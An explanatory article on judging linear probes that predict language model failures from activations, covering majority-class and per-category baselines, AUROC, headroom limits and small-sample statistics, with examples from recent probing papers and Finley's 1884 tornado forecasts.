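# Linear probes and majority-class baselines: judging probe accuracy when a model rarely fails

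## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy counts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to see whether they contain a particular piece of information. Training the probe does not change the network. With language models, that information is often whether the model will fail, for example by answering a question wrongly or going off track during a long task.

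Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and gets 30 wrong, and a probe predicts whether each answer is right with 97% accuracy. The probe may not have identified any of the 30 failures. A rule that ignores the model and always predicts success would also be 97% accurate, because it is right on the other 970 prompts.

### From activations to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token position, and the next layer works from those lists. Each list is often thousands of numbers long. Activations depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

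A probe reads a model at a chosen layer and position, and the position determines how much of the task the model has already done. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reads the last few positions of the prompt, after the question and before the first word of the answer. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that work through a task in rounds of actions, and reads the final token of each round's action.

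The rest of the recipe is short. Run the model on a set of prompts and store one activation vector, h, for each. Check the model's answers and label each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then fit a logistic regression, which is a list of weights w, one for each number in h, plus a constant b. The predicted risk of failure is

sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. The sigmoid maps this sum plus b to a risk between 0 and 1. With three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.4, 1, −2) and b = −1, the total is −2.2 and the risk is about 0.10. Fitting means finding the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A cut-off, 0.5 by default, turns the risk into a yes-or-no prediction.

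A probe's accuracy should be measured on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to fit it. When a probe has several thousand weights and only 1,000 training examples, some setting of the weights will almost always separate the failures from the successes perfectly, whatever the labels are, so the probe's accuracy on its training data is almost meaningless.

Choosing the layer is also a kind of fitting. If a researcher tries thirty layers and reports the best test score, some of that score is luck. *Legible Failures* (2026) deals with this by shuffling 600 trials, then using the first 200 to fit the probe, the next 200 to choose the layer, and the last 200 to produce the reported numbers. If repeated attempts at one task are split between training and test data, a probe could also score well just by recognising the task. Ruan and colleagues ran each task in TextCraft, a text-based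 crafting game, eight times and kept all eight attempts on the same side of every split.

### The early probing studies

In one of the first studies of linear probes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image recognition network and trained it to predict the same image labels as the network itself. They blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network, so that measuring the network would not change it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, probe error on validation images fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block they measured.

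Each layer computes only from the previous layer's output, so later layers can lose information about the picture but can't add any. Alain and Bengio interpret the later layers as putting the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A poor probe score therefore doesn't show that a fact is missing from a layer, since the fact may be there in a form that no weighted sum picks up.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, built ten tasks about simple properties of sentences, one of them the tense of the main verb. They balanced the classes, so always guessing the same tense scores 50.0%. A probe on a network trained to translate English into French scored 89.5% on tense. But a probe on the same kind of network with random, untrained weights scored 89.2%, and one on a plain average of the word vectors that fed the network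 scored 89.1%. Almost all of the nearly 40-point gain over guessing was therefore available from the word vectors alone.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, found much the same when they probed for parts of speech and for finer grammatical tags. With all the labelled data available to the probe, an untrained network trailed the best trained one by only 3 points on the first task and 8 on the second. They also used a sterner guessing rule, which gives each word the tag it most often had in the training data. On the finer tags that rule alone scored 71.6%, out of more than 1,300 possible tags. (In both of these studies the main probes were small neural networks, not linear ones. The problem of what to compare a score with is the same.)

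In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering that requires a baseline and, ideally, an estimate of the best achievable score. Belinkov thought that probing, with proper controls, could support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, but absolute claims about how good a representation is seemed hard to justify. A probe's score also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

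### Probing for failure

Tense and part of speech are properties of the input, so their labels don't depend on the model, and an experimenter can collect equal numbers of past and present verbs. Much recent probing instead tries to predict the outcome of the model's own behaviour. Those labels don't exist until the model has run, and the number of "failure" labels depends on how good the model is.

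Failure rates vary widely between models and benchmarks. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, failed on 47.5% of problems when it gave a single answer to each. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, failed on 8.0% at its highest reasoning setting, with a majority vote over five answers. On a coding benchmark, a small Qwen model failed on 86% of problems even with five tries at each. Strong models also have few failures to study. *Legible Failures* reports probe accuracy on the trials each model got wrong, but it gives no figure for two of its 16 models because each got fewer than 30 of 200 trials wrong.

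People put up with this because a working failure probe would be useful, for example as an early warning. An agent that has misunderstood its task can generate thousands of tokens before anyone sees the bad result, and a warning would let the operator stop it, call in a human or change strategy. Ruan and colleagues found that monitors which saw only the agent's behaviour did barely better than chance in the first round, while probes on its activations were already informative. They cut the tokens generated by up to 60.2% by aborting the runs that the probes predicted would fail, with a target of letting 90% of the runs that would have succeeded finish.

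A probe can detect failures reliably but too late to warn of them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes on responses that degenerate into loops. With the models Apertus and Llama, the alarm came before the loop began in more than half of cases. With Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but the first alarm typically came after the loop had started.

Probes can also help route questions between models. If a probe can estimate a model's chance of success before the model writes anything, a system can send easy questions to cheap models and keep the expensive one for the rest. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five model configurations and, for each question, picked the configuration with the highest estimated chance of success after subtracting a penalty for cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most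 expensive configuration for about 70% less money.

Some researchers use the probe as evidence about the model. If activations stored before the answer predict a failure, something in the model's state at that point correlates with failing. This use is the main reason for keeping the probe linear. A more powerful classifier might work out whether the model will fail from other information in the activations, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which fits a separate logistic regression to every layer to detect errors, treats success by a linear probe as the standard test of whether a model has encoded a feature.

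### What accuracy counts

The failure rate, written p, is the share of inputs on which the model fails. Thirty failures in 1,000 prompts make p = 0.03.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more frequent outcome, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.03, it is 97%. For the coding model that fails 86% of the time, always predicting failure gives a baseline of 86%. Some current papers show this baseline alongside their results. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots probe accuracy by layer, with a dotted line at the majority baseline for each of its five targets.

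Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. A probe that is right about 940 successes and 20 failures out of 1,000 prompts has an accuracy of 96%. The two kinds of right answer go into one pot, in proportion to how common they are:

accuracy = p × (share of failures flagged) + (1 − p) × (share of successes not flagged).

If the model fails on 3% of examples (p = 0.03), detecting failures can add at most 3 percentage points to the probe's accuracy. The other 97 come from labeling successes correctly, and a probe that always predicts success gets all 97.

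The rule that always predicts success gets 970 of the 1,000 cases right. Compared with that rule, a probe gains one right answer for each failure it flags and loses one for each success it flags by mistake. It therefore scores exactly 97% whenever its catches and false alarms are equal in number, whether it catches none of the failures, 12 of them, or all 30. A probe that flagged all 30 failures but also raised 50 false alarms would score 95%, which is worse than the rule that finds no failures, yet someone who wanted early warning would readily choose the probe.

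A probe fitted in the usual way tends to predict failure rarely. When the constant b is fitted without a penalty, logistic regression gives the training examples an average predicted risk equal to the failure rate, here 0.03. Unless the signal is strong, hardly any example exceeds the cut-off of 0.5. One remedy is to give failures more weight during fitting. *ContactGuard* (2026), which uses a linear probe to predict when a robot's action will fail, weights each outcome in inverse proportion to its frequency. In the 1,000-prompt case, each failure would count about 16.7 times and each success about half. A probe fitted that way predicts failure more often, so its accuracy may well fall below 97% even if it has become more useful.

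AUROC needs no cut-off because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A rule that gives every prompt the same score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, however rare failures are.

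Accuracy and AUROC can disagree completely. Imagine a probe that gives each of the 30 failures a risk of 0.30 and each of the 970 successes a risk of 0.02. No score reaches 0.5, so the probe flags nothing and its accuracy is 97%, the same as the majority baseline. Yet every failure ranks above every success, and the AUROC is a perfect 1. An accuracy that merely equals the baseline is therefore no proof that the activations hold nothing of use. (A high AUROC has its own weakness when the data mix many tasks: it may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found for agents.)

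Accuracy and AUROC can also move in opposite directions on real models. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium to high, its success rate on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 86.6% to 91.4% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64. The accuracy of always predicting success would have risen by more than five points, so accuracy alone could have made the probe appear to improve while it was getting worse at telling failures from successes.

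## Computing the majority baseline, overall and for each category

### The pooled baseline

The pooled baseline is the majority baseline, max(p, 1 − p), computed over all the inputs as one group. It has to be computed on the same inputs as the probe's score, because the failure rate can vary a lot within one benchmark. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions. If refusals count as failures, the model fails on 70.0% of them, so the pooled baseline is 70.0%. On the 296 questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, the baseline is 52.7%.

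The classic case of a forecaster ignoring this baseline dates from 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. He made forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times. In total, 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%.

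Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Finley's forecasts did contain information, since a tornado followed 28% of the tornado forecasts and less than 1% of the others. They were less accurate than Gilbert's rule because the 72 false alarms outnumbered the 28 hits.

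Comparing a probe with a coin toss is a milder version of the same mistake. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports both baselines for a task in which the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A coin toss scores 50%, but always giving the more frequent answer scores 78.33%. A logistic regression probe on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored 81.21%, which is 31 points above a coin toss but less than 3 above the majority baseline. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, all three of the paper's probing methods scored exactly 78.33%, presumably because they had learned to give the same answer every time.

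### A separate guess for each category

The pooled baseline describes someone who guesses without seeing the input. A probe has more to go on than that, since activations usually carry plenty of information about what kind of input the model is processing. Suppose a test set has three categories of prompt:

| Category | Prompts | Failure rate | Failures | Better guess | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
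| A | 500 | 2% | 10 | success | 490 |
| B | 300 | 40% | 120 | success | 180 |
| C | 200 | 90% | 180 | failure | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 31% | 310 | – | 850 |

The model fails on 310 of the 1,000 prompts, so always predicting success is right 690 times and the pooled baseline is 69%. Someone who knows only the category would predict success in A and B and failure in C, and would be right 850 times. That is the per-category majority baseline, 85%. In general it is

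Σ w_k · max(p_k, 1 − p_k),

where w_k is category k's share of the inputs and p_k is the failure rate within it. Here the sum is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.85.

Suppose a paper reports a probe with 85% accuracy on these prompts, next to a baseline of 69%. A probe that recognised only the category would get exactly this score. It would make the same prediction for the 120 failures in B as for the 180 successes there, so the 16-point gap doesn't show that a probe has learned anything about which individual prompts the model gets wrong. The category-only probe would gain all 16 points in C, where predicting failure instead of success raises the number of correct predictions from 20 to 180.

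Recognising a category can be very easy for a linear probe. On ConfabQA, a probe on Qwen's activations separated questions about events after the training cutoff from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. (Nearly all of the later questions name a year, and a classifier that used only simple features of the text, such as the year, got 95.2%.)

A score of 85% doesn't prove that the probe used only the category, though. A probe that got 490 prompts right in A, 240 in B and 120 in C would also score 85%. It would be 20 points above the baseline in B and 30 points below it in C. The probe's accuracy for each category is therefore worth printing next to that category's baseline, along with the totals.

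In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) describe the same problem in weather forecasting. They imagine a planet with two small islands where the weather is unpredictable, so the best available forecast is a random draw from the island's own climate. They simulated 40,000 days of these forecasts and scored them on whether the temperature would be above zero. The forecasts had no skill by construction, but three standard skill scores rose as Hamill and Juras made one island warmer and the other colder, and became nearly perfect when the difference was big enough. This happened because the usual way of calculating the scores compares every forecast with the average climate of both islands.

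One of those three scores is a rescaled AUROC, so switching from accuracy to AUROC doesn't remove the problem. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately. For a single number, they suggest averaging the separate scores, weighted by each climate's share of the samples, the same weighting as w_k above.

### Why the per-category baseline is never lower

When both baselines come from the same counts, the per-category baseline can't be lower than the overall one, because someone guessing separately for each category could still guess the overall majority class every time and do equally well.

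For every category, max(p_k, 1 − p_k) is at least p_k and at least 1 − p_k. The weighted average of the p_k is p, so the weighted average of the maxima is at least the larger of p and 1 − p. This also follows from the convexity of max(x, 1 − x). Its graph is a V with its lowest point at x = 0.5, and a straight line joining two points on the V never passes below it.

The two baselines are equal when the same outcome is more common in every category (an even split counts as either). Otherwise, if success is more common overall, the difference is the sum of w_k(2p_k − 1) over the categories in which the model fails more than half the time. In the example, C is the only such category, so the difference is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16 points.

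Murphy's table divides Finley's forecasts into four groups by month and by the length of the period they covered. "No tornado" was by far the more frequent outcome in each group, so the baseline stays at 98.2% after the split. The split also shows that Finley did worse than Gilbert's rule in three of the groups but better in the eight-hour forecasts for May, where he got 550 of 558 right and the rule got 544.

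The category can carry information about failure even when the two baselines are equal. Without C, both baselines in the example are 83.75%, even though a prompt in B is twenty times as likely to fail as one in A. Accuracy doesn't reflect that difference, because success is still the better guess in both categories, but AUROC does. A score that ranks every prompt in B as riskier than every prompt in A has an AUROC of 0.83 on the remaining 800 prompts. So if a paper reports AUROC, equal accuracy baselines don't rule out the category as an explanation for the probe's score.

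### The same probe against four baselines

ConfabQA has two built-in groupings. The questions cover four domains (science, history, culture and cinema), and each one concerns a well-known fact, an obscure fact or something from after the cutoff. The best linear probe on Qwen's activations predicted whether the answer would be correct with 82.4% accuracy. The paper's counts of right and wrong answers give these baselines:

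| Grouping | Majority baseline | Gap above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 12.4 points |
| Domain | 70.0% | 12.4 points |
| Well-known, obscure or after the cutoff | 74.5% | 7.9 points |
| Domain, and before or after the cutoff | 76.9% | 5.5 points |

Splitting by domain doesn't change the baseline, because the model fails on most questions in all four domains, from 64% in science to 85% in cinema. The second grouping raises the baseline because the model gets 62% of the well-known questions right, so predicting success is more accurate for those.

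Combining domain with the cutoff date raises the baseline further. Qwen answered 77% of the earlier history questions correctly and only 10% of the later ones, a contrast that the domain figure for history averages away. In science the contrast runs the other way, with 29% right before the cutoff and 42% after it. More than half of the probe's original gap has gone by this point, and the baseline still uses nothing except two labels per question. (A classifier that also used simple features of the question's text reached 80.0%.)

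### Choosing the categories

Since the gap depends on the grouping, researchers should fix the grouping before they see the probe's results. Someone who chose the grouping afterwards could report a gap of either 12.4 or 5.5 points for the same probe on the same questions, and both numbers would be correct.

A category has to be something known before the model runs, such as the topic, the type of task or the benchmark a question came from. The length of the model's answer doesn't qualify, because the run produces it and it may partly reveal the outcome. The category also mustn't determine the label by definition. When *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trains a probe to predict whether a question falls before or after the cutoff, the question's category already contains the answer, so a baseline that uses it scores 100%. The paper reports that number but leaves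 it out of the comparison.

The best groupings to try are those that could explain the probe's success without reference to the model's errors. One that is easy to overlook is the source of the data. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must decide whether to intervene in a conversation or stay silent. The examples that called for intervention came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe trained on the mixture might only be telling the two sources apart. Within individual families of scenarios, the probe's performance before the model had reasoned fell close to that of a text-only baseline, but its performance after the reasoning remained close to perfect.

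Dividing the categories further to be safe can raise the baseline even when the divisions are meaningless. By the convexity argument, dividing a category can never lower a baseline computed from the same counts.

### Learning the majority outcome from training data

The calculations so far used the test labels twice, first to find each category's more frequent outcome and then to score the guess of that outcome. This inflates the baseline only slightly when there are a few large categories, but more when there are many small ones. With one prompt per category, the baseline is always 100%, whatever the model does.

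*Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* (Braga-Neto, 2009) reviews the theory of this kind of guessing, which genomics researchers use to predict a cell's state from the activity of a few genes. Accuracy measured on the same data used to choose the guesses is on average at least as high as the best possible rule's accuracy, while the accuracy of those guesses on new data is on average no higher than the best possible rule's. The gap between same-data accuracy and the best possible rule's accuracy tends to be larger when there are many categories for the amount of data.

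Suppose the true failure rate is 30% in every category, so that the categories are useless and the right baseline is 70%. The expected results are as follows, with ties counted as a guess of success:

| Prompts per category | Scored on the same prompts | Scored on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 71.2% | 68.1% |

The middle column understates the probe's performance. The right-hand column overstates it, since a baseline of 58% would make a worthless probe look 12 points better than it is.

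The usual remedy is to learn each category's majority outcome from the probe's training data and score those guesses on its test data. Categories with too few training examples get the overall majority instead. *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (2020) does this with individual words as the categories. Its baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gives words absent from that data the most frequent tag overall, the common-noun tag. The overall majority can also break ties within a category. If the per-category baseline still scores below the pooled one, the pooled one is the fairer comparison.

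The baseline and the probe should use the same amount of training data, because the amount can change which one scores higher. Zhang and Bowman guessed each word's most frequent fine-grained grammatical tag and got 71.6% accuracy with the full training data, 68.3% with 10% of the sentences, and 62.3% with 1%. The probe on an untrained network beat this rule with the full data but did worse with 1% of the sentences.

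When there is too little data to set some aside, one can predict each input's outcome from the majority outcome of the other inputs in its category. Braga-Neto notes that this leave-one-out estimate is almost unbiased but varies more from sample to sample. It also gives an accuracy of 0% when a category is evenly split. With five failures and five successes, for example, removing a failure leaves four failures and five successes, so the rule wrongly predicts success. Removing a success likewise makes it wrongly predict failure.

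A baseline for each category can be learned from training data only if the categories appear in both the training and test sets. Ruan and colleagues kept all of an agent's attempts at one task on the same side of the split, so every test task is new and a per-task baseline has no training examples for it. The baseline can instead use a broader category, such as the type of task, or a separate predictor of task difficulty. Even a properly learned baseline is estimated from a limited sample, so a gap of a point or two between the probe and the baseline means little without a confidence interval.

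### Is recognising a risky category useful?

If the model fails on 90% of the prompts in C, a probe that recognises C could still be useful in a warning system. Flagging all of C catches 180 of the 310 failures with 20 false alarms, a trade-off many operators would welcome.

That's right for an alarm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared ways of allocating a fixed token budget to agents, and found that allocating it by task difficulty worked better than relying only on aborting runs that looked likely to fail. But an operator who already knows each prompt's category doesn't need a probe, because they could raise the same alarms from a list of the three categories' failure rates. The probe is useful when prompts arrive without category labels and nobody has an easier way to sort them.

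The objection fails when the claim is about the model, for example that its activations reflect its own error. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that attempted two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once, so the pooled baseline for the 20 runs is 50%. Predicting success for every run of the first task and failure for every run of the second is right 18 times, or 90%, without any information about the individual runs.

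A probe with 90% accuracy on these runs may only be identifying the task and predicting its more common outcome. If the activations encoded errors, they would differ between the one failed attempt at the first task and the nine successful ones. The 40-point gap over the pooled baseline is not evidence of such a difference. In the example with A, B and C, a probe that separated B's 120 failures from its 180 successes would be evidence of one.

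### Two meanings of "class"

Papers often call a category a "class" and refer to a per-class majority baseline. But "class" is also the standard word for the outcome a classifier has to predict, and it nearly always means that in "class imbalance" and "majority class". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses the word both ways, with "majority class" for the more frequent outcome and "cutoff class" for whether a question falls before or after the training cutoff.

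*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a probe that predicts how a robot-control model will fail, so its classes are kinds of failure. The paper compares the probe with a majority baseline. On the benchmark LIBERO-X, the probe's accuracy on tasks that had appeared in training was up to 149% higher than the baseline's. This increase is relative, so if the baseline were 20%, the probe would score about 50%. Although the paper uses the word "class" throughout, the figure is not corrected for groups of inputs.

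Confusing the two meanings of "class" makes the baseline meaningless. If the classes are success and failure, every member of the failure class is a failure, so a per-class majority baseline is 100% by definition. A reader can usually tell which meaning applies by asking whether someone could have assigned an input to its class before the model ran.

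## Why a probe adds nothing where the model does not fail

If a model answers every prompt in a category correctly, always predicting success is 100% accurate, and no probe can do better. When failures are rare, a probe can improve on the accuracy of always predicting success by at most the failure rate.

### The limit, stated three ways

A perfect probe is 100% accurate, and the majority baseline is the larger of p and 1 − p. The headroom, the most any probe could gain over the baseline, is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p.

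The variance of the outcome sets a similar limit on probes that predict a risk instead of a yes or no. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the average outcome is the failure rate, p. Failures make up a share p of the inputs and differ from this average by 1 − p, while successes make up the rest and differ from it by p. The variance is the average squared difference, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Predicting a risk of p for every input gives a mean squared error equal to this variance. A perfect probe would have an error of zero, so the most that any probe can improve on the constant prediction is p(1 − p).

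Entropy measures the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The information the activations carry about the outcome is this entropy minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. That uncertainty can't be negative, so the information can't exceed H(p). This limit holds for every layer and every probe, linear or not.

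| Failure rate | Variance | Headroom | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 points | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 points | 0.47 bits |
| 3% | 0.029 | 3 points | 0.19 bits |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1 point | 0.08 bits |
| 0% | 0 | 0 points | 0 bits |

The same limits apply to a model that nearly always fails. In experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave one answer to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American school students, and failed them all, which left nothing for a failure probe to predict.

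Across several categories, the headroom above the per-category baseline is the sum of w_k · min(p_k, 1 − p_k). In the earlier example, category A has half of the prompts but only 1 of the 15 points of headroom.

Rare failures don't cap the AUROC a probe can reach, but they do make AUROC unreliable. Even with a single failure in the data, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 by giving that failure the highest score.

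### What breaks when failures run out

Logistic regression needs examples of both outcomes. If every training label is "success", lowering the constant b always makes the labels more probable, so the fit has no finite solution and the predicted risks approach zero. AUROC is also undefined when every label is the same, because there are no failure-success pairs to compare. According to *Version 1.6* (2024), the release notes of scikit-learn, a Python library researchers often use to fit probes, the AUROC function now returns "not a number" and a warning in this case. If a script skips these values when averaging over categories, the average covers fewer categories than a reader would assume.

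Even a few failures may not be enough for cross-validation, which splits the data into folds and tests the probe on each fold after training it on the others. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide gives an example with 50 cases, five of them from the rare class. Splitting the list into three folds in its original order puts all five rare cases in the third fold. AUROC is then undefined on the first two folds, and the probe tested on the third is trained without any rare cases.

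Shuffling the list first still leaves at least one fold without a failure about 96% of the time when there are 1,000 prompts, five failures and five folds. Stratified splitting, which distributes the failures as evenly as possible, avoids the error messages. But according to the guide, it also makes the folds more alike, so the spread of scores between folds no longer reflects the real uncertainty.

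Suppose the test set contains five failures and the probe flags three. Its recall, the share of failures it flags, is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the probe might miss most failures or catch nearly all of them.

The usual formula for error bars hides this problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it can give impossible values or no uncertainty when samples are small. For three out of five it gives 17% to 103%, and for five out of five, 100% to 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is somewhat narrower than the exact interval and runs from 23% to 88% for three out of five. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side takes roughly 100 failures, or more than 3,000 prompts at a failure rate of 3% and nearly 10,000 at 1%.

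### An average that depends on two failures

A handful of failures can change the conclusion of a whole study. The linear probe's AUROC that fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B is an average over three benchmarks of very different sizes, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Benchmark | Test questions | Failures at high effort | Linear probe, low effort | Linear probe, high effort | Nonlinear probe, high effort |
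|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | about 400 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | about 74 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

AIME accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in the average AUROC, and on MATH the AUROC didn't fall. The rising success rates that the paper prints beside the average are for MATH alone. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the probe got worse as the model got better. AMC, another school contest, provides better evidence, though it isn't part of the average. The model still failed about 485 of the 2,975 AMC test questions at high effort, and the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

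With two failures and 28 successes, AUROC is computed from only 56 success-failure pairs. If a probe's scores were random, its AUROC on these 30 questions would have a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.015 on MATH. Random scores could easily produce the linear probe's 0.375, and about one time in ten they would produce an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the nonlinear probe's 0.858.

At high effort, the nonlinear probe averaged 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. The paper takes this gap as a sign that the information about success is still present but in a less linear form. However, the linear probe did better on both larger benchmarks, so this interpretation depends on how the two probes ranked two AIME questions.

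With a majority vote over five answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B got only one of the 30 AIME 2025 questions right. A probe trained on GSM8K ranked that question as the most likely success, which gave the probe an AUROC of 1.000. Random scores would have a 1 in 30 chance of producing the same result.

### Zero failures in the sample

A model that succeeds on all 100 test prompts in a category may still fail on others like them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after zero failures is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 100 prompts, the limit is about 3%.

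Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests, where the failures are harmful outputs. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is still consistent with a rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs in such a test 59% of the time.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same prompt usually aren't. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts at each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends calculating the final interval with a statistical model that accounts for the clustering.

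A probe could add nothing on that test set because the model never failed on it. This doesn't show that a probe would be useless on a million new prompts, which would include 5,700 failures at a failure rate of 0.57%.

### Setting a minimum number of failures

*Legible Failures* set in advance how many failures a result would need. Its probes are meant to recover the right answer from the activations, even on trials where the model gives a wrong one, rather than to predict whether the model will fail. Each trial lists eight names, each paired with an action word, then adds 64 random tokens as a distraction and asks for the word paired with one of the names. The main score is the probe's accuracy on the trials the model got wrong, where picking one of the eight listed words at random would score 12.5%.

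The number of wrong trials therefore determines how precise the score is. Before running the experiment, the researchers set a minimum of 30 expected wrong trials in a test set of 200. With 30 wrong trials, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 9 points. Two of the 16 models fell short. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was right 94.3% of the time, which left about 11 wrong trials, and Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time, which left about four. With four trials, the only possible scores are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

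The paper doesn't report either score or count it as a negative result, because a model that provides no measurement shouldn't lower the estimate. The other 14 models had between 63 and 178 wrong trials each. On those trials, the probe's accuracy averaged 19.6 points above the 12.5% baseline, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6, and it beat the baseline for 12 of the 14 models. Counting the two missing models as zeros would have lowered the average to about 17 points.

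Without the two excluded models, the average describes only models that fail fairly often. Among the 14 that remain, the probe tended to recover more of the right answers in the more accurate models (a rank correlation of 0.63). The paper suggests that the two excluded models might have scored highest. That may be true, but it extends the trend to models whose failures were too few to measure.

The paper applies no such minimum to its AUROC results on detecting failures, which it reports for all 16 models on the grounds that each contributes 200 trials. But the precision of AUROC depends heavily on how often the rarer outcome occurs. With four failures in 200 trials, the AUROC of a useless score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the figures for Qwen2.5-14B are weak evidence on their own. The paper's detection score, which compares the probe's answer with the model's, beat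 the model's own confidence by 0.079 on average, and dropping the two models would raise this only slightly, to about 0.086.

No single minimum sample size suits every study, because small differences between probes take more data to detect than large ones. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) recommend running a small pilot study and using the difference between two probes to estimate how much data a reliable comparison needs. If that difference is tiny, such as half a point, the probes may not really differ, and more data would not change that. They tested the method on tasks with balanced classes, so when failures are rare, a researcher also has to check how many failures the recommended sample would contain.

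An old rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight. By that rule, a probe with 4,096 weights would need about 41,000 failures, which hardly any study has. Probes can work with far fewer because training penalizes large weights, but only a test on held-out failures can show whether the penalty has worked.

### Found nothing, nothing to find, or too little data

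A probe that scores no better than the baseline can lead to three different conclusions:

- **The probe found nothing.** The test set had enough failures to reveal a useful signal, and the probe showed none.
- **There was nothing to find.** The outcome hardly varied, so even a perfect probe would have gained almost nothing.
- **The data could not tell.** The results fit both a useless probe and a useful one.

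A probe's failure to beat the majority-class baseline counts against it only if there was room to improve on the baseline and enough data to detect an improvement. To check this, a researcher can decide in advance on the smallest gap in accuracy that would matter, say 5 points. If the headroom above the baseline is less than 5 points, no probe could have achieved that gap, and the result needs no further test. Otherwise, the researcher computes a 95% interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies below 5 points, the probe found nothing that matters. If it includes both zero and 5 points, the result is inconclusive.

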